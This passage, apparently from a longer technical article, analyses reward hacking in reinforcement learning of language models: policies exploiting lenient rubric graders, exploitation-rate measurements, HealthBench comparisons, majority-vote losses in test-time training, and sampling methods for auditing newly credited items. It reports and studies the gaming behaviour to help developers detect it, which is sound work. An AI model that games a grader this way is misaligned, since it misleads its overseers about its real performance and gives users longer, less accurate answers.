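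In each domain, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses without affecting the reward. On the untrained model's responses, the panel's majority judged 10.3% of the weak grader's medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts to be wrong acceptances, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong grader.

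Every 25 training iterations, the researchers tested the policy on 300 held-out questions per domain. They counted a criterion as newly credited if the training grader accepted it now but had rejected it 25 iterations earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If ten criteria of equal weight are newly credited and the judges unanimously reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

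| Domain and training grader | Exploitation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Medical, weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak medical grader, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the pattern is not limited to a small model. However, each configuration had only one training seed.

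The rate counts a credit as undeserved only when all three judges reject the criterion, so it is a lower bound relative to the panel. The true rate could still be lower, since all three judges may wrongly reject the same criterion, and judges from different companies often share mistakes. When the researchers compared graders with human experts, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored just over 80 in both domains on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong training grader did practically as well, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the undeserved credits under the strong grader may therefore be the panel's mistakes, but the large rise under the weak medical grader is harder to explain that way.

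Results on an outside benchmark support the panel's account. The researchers tested both medical runs on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, and had GPT-4.1 grade the responses.

| Training step | Panel's score, weak grader | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
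| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. It still finished well above the untrained model, which means much of its early improvement was real.

### Reading the exploitation rate

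Even a policy that never changes keeps getting new credits, because it writes a different response each time, so the starting rate of 39% does not mean that 39% of what the policy learned in training was exploits. Suppose an unchanging policy always meets 50 criteria, and on 50 others it writes something that the grader wrongly accepts half the time. On average, a third of all its credits are undeserved, but all of its new credits are, because only the grades on the second group change.

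The rise from 39% to 65% is more informative than the starting level, but it could reflect undeserved credits becoming more common or deserved ones becoming rarer as real learning slowed. The panel's score levelled off while the training reward kept climbing, so both probably happened.

The rate can also be low when the score is badly inflated. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with decimal sums, the near-miss graders were accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so there were few new credits left to count after that. Interpreting the exploitation rate therefore also requires the total number of accepted wrong answers.

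Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models classify the 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. In 36.0% of them, the response met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the response had left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related claim or topic in place of the required one. These shares barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have produced more errors of the same kinds rather than new kinds. In the experiment with weak unit tests, by contrast, the share of accepted programs that were wrong did not grow.

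When the researchers compared responses to the same question across checkpoints, they also found that false claims rose with the rubric score, with a modest correlation of about 0.18. The pooled data from all questions and checkpoints did not show this relationship, because hard questions tend to produce both low scores and many false claims.

A stricter reading of the rubric would not have solved this problem. In the strong medical run, three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. Responses had nearly tripled in length. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.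 Auditing newly credited criteria can reveal verdicts that break the rubric, but it can't reveal faults in the rubric itself.

### Losses hidden by a majority vote

The 10 items that went from right to accepted wrong are a small part of the example, but this transition can dominate in another kind of training. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) studied training that takes 64 responses per problem from the policy and uses the majority answer as the reference. Once a wrong answer becomes more common than the right one, right answers get no reward and become even rarer.

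The researchers used the true answers only to follow each problem. They counted a problem as lost if the policy initially got it right at least half the time and its accuracy then fell by more than 20 points. They counted it as newly learned if accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Over three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% newly learned. Pass@1, the average share of right responses on the test, stayed flat or rose. The results on MATH-500 show how much the models differed:

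| Model | Pass@1, before → after | Lost | Newly learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama lost 269 problems on this benchmark, nearly four-fifths of all the losses behind the 21.6%, so the pooled figure mostly reflects the weakest model.

Comparing 21.6% with 0.7% also exaggerates the damage, because the definitions are not symmetrical. A fall from 60% to 35% counts as a loss, but a rise from 40% to 90% doesn't count as learning. The starting accuracy is an average over the first three checkpoints, which may already include early gains. This would help explain how Qwen3-4B could gain 36 points when almost no items counted as newly learned.

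Llama's figures are also hard to reconcile. Only 2.8% of its problems stayed reliably right, and accuracy on the lost problems fell by 63 points on average. Adding up the categories gives a final accuracy of at most about 31%, yet the published pass@1 is 52.1%. The two figures come from different samples of responses, and perhaps from different checkpoints. There is good evidence that a majority vote can lock in wrong answers, but the exact number of lost problems is uncertain.

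More votes would help with only some of these errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors where the policy's most common answer is wrong from errors where the sample's most common answer happens to differ from the policy's. A larger sample corrects the second kind but makes the first more consistent.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests why the average can rise anyway. In its tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, errors from majority voting were specific to each problem. When a rule about response length made the same share of rewards wrong, the errors pushed the policy in a common direction across problems. Problem-specific errors could therefore largely cancel out in the policy's general behaviour while still ruining its answers to problems it sees repeatedly.

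A developer can watch for this without knowing the right answers by tracking how often each problem's majority answer changes, as Lin and colleagues did. The changes were frequent while several answers competed, then became rare as one took over, and pass@1 dropped only later. Their remedy reduces the reward while the majority is unstable, gives common minority answers a small reward, and skips most updates on problems where one answer has taken over after competing with others. On MATH-500, it lowered Llama's share of lost problems from 53.8% to 24.0% and raised pass@1 from 52.1% to 57.3%.

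### Audit newly credited items first

In most training runs, a person or a more reliable grader has to check the answers, but can check only some of them. New exploits are much easier to find among newly credited items than among all accepted ones.

Suppose partway through the 1,000-item run, the training grader accepts 630 items. Of these, 120 are newly credited, including 10 new exploits. The developer checks 50 answers at random.

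| Pool | Items | New exploits found on average | Chance of finding none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All accepted | 630 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Newly credited | 120 | 4.2 | 0.3% |

In the larger pool, 580 of the 630 answers go unchecked, so the check misses the first exploit with probability 580/630. If it misses the first, it misses the second with probability 579/629, and so on down to 571/621 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 43% chance of missing all ten. To bring this down to 0.3%, the developer would have to check about 270 answers.

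Developers should compare the current checkpoint with the model at the start of training or with an early checkpoint they have audited. If they compare it only with the previous checkpoint, as in the rubric experiment, an exploit that first appeared two checkpoints ago no longer counts as new. It is also worth auditing a smaller random sample of the items accepted both times, because some right answers may have turned into wrong ones that the verifier still accepts.

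Developers can also use audited verdicts to correct the training signal, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* does. The correction makes wrong answers that the verifier accepts less likely and right answers more likely, as long as it outweighs the effect of the faulty reward. Developers who do this should measure the outcome on other items, because the policy has been trained on the audited ones.

### Group items before looking at the results

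Grouping can show where the undeserved credits are. In the 1,000-item example, they all fall in one group:

| Items | Rejected before | Newly credited | Wrong among these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 ordinary | 350 | 110 (31% of rejected) | 0 |
| 200 lenient | 140 | 100 (71% of rejected) | 100 |

The training grader's scores alone show that the policy gained credit on lenient items more than twice as fast. That is a reason to audit those items more heavily, but it doesn't prove an exploit, because they may simply be easier to learn. Gupta and Joshi mention an audio model that got about two-thirds of one gain from a single template of speech sounds, a pattern that an average would also have hidden.

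Items are easy to group by type of answer. For the tolerance that Xin found, the useful division is between whole numbers below 10,000 and larger ones. If the test has few large answers, the developer can add more. Other graders require other divisions, such as between intervals, fractions and multi-part answers.

Another way is to measure leniency before training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this in the preregistered experiment with weak unit tests by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model. The same procedure works in mathematics if a reference grader regrades the accepted answers.

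A measured leniency of zero can be misleading on hard items, where few answers pass. In Zhang's experiment, three tasks looked clean in advance, yet the stronger tests rejected more than half of the programs that earned rewards on them during training. Only one, four and one of the 16 initial programs had passed the weak tests. If none of n accepted answers is wrong, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true share is

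1 − 0.025^(1/n)

This is 98% for one accepted answer, 60% for four and still 21% for 16. Items with only a few accepted answers therefore belong in a separate group labelled "unknown". This matters because exploits are also most likely to take over on hard items.

Training can also make a rare kind of wrong answer common, so the newly credited items in the apparently clean group need some auditing too.

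### Items that change by chance

With one response per item at each checkpoint, some items gain or lose credit even if training hasn't changed the policy. If the grader accepts the policy's responses to an item with probability p, the item has a p(1 − p) chance of appearing newly credited and the same chance of appearing lost. At p = 0.5, each chance is 25%. The total score barely moves because gains and losses roughly cancel, but the transition table shows many changes that are only sampling noise.

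Multiple-choice tests have the additional problem of lucky guesses. If a test has k options and the model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of items that guessing alone turns from right to wrong as

(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, this is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2% of items. Lucky guesses matter less on open-answer mathematics problems, but responses still vary.

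The remedy is to sample each item several times at both checkpoints. With eight responses per checkpoint, a developer could call an item newly credited if the grader accepted at most two at the early checkpoint and at least six at the late one. An item whose acceptance probability p has not changed would pass this test at most 2.1% of the time, with the maximum at p = 0.5. With 16 responses and limits of four and twelve, the maximum is about 0.15%. These rules miss smaller changes, so it also helps to compare each item's average share of right, wrong but accepted, and rejected responses between checkpoints.

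The developer can estimate the remaining noise by sampling the early checkpoint twice, treating the second set of samples as if it came from a later checkpoint, and building the same transition table. If this table shows 30 newly credited items and the real comparison shows 35, noise can account for most of the 35. Grading the two sets separately also captures changes caused by a language-model grader's inconsistent verdicts.

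Zhang warns against choosing groups after seeing the data, and collecting more responses does not prevent this problem. If a developer tries 20 independent groupings, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The developer needs to test any suspicious group found this way on new items before concluding that the policy has learned an exploit there.
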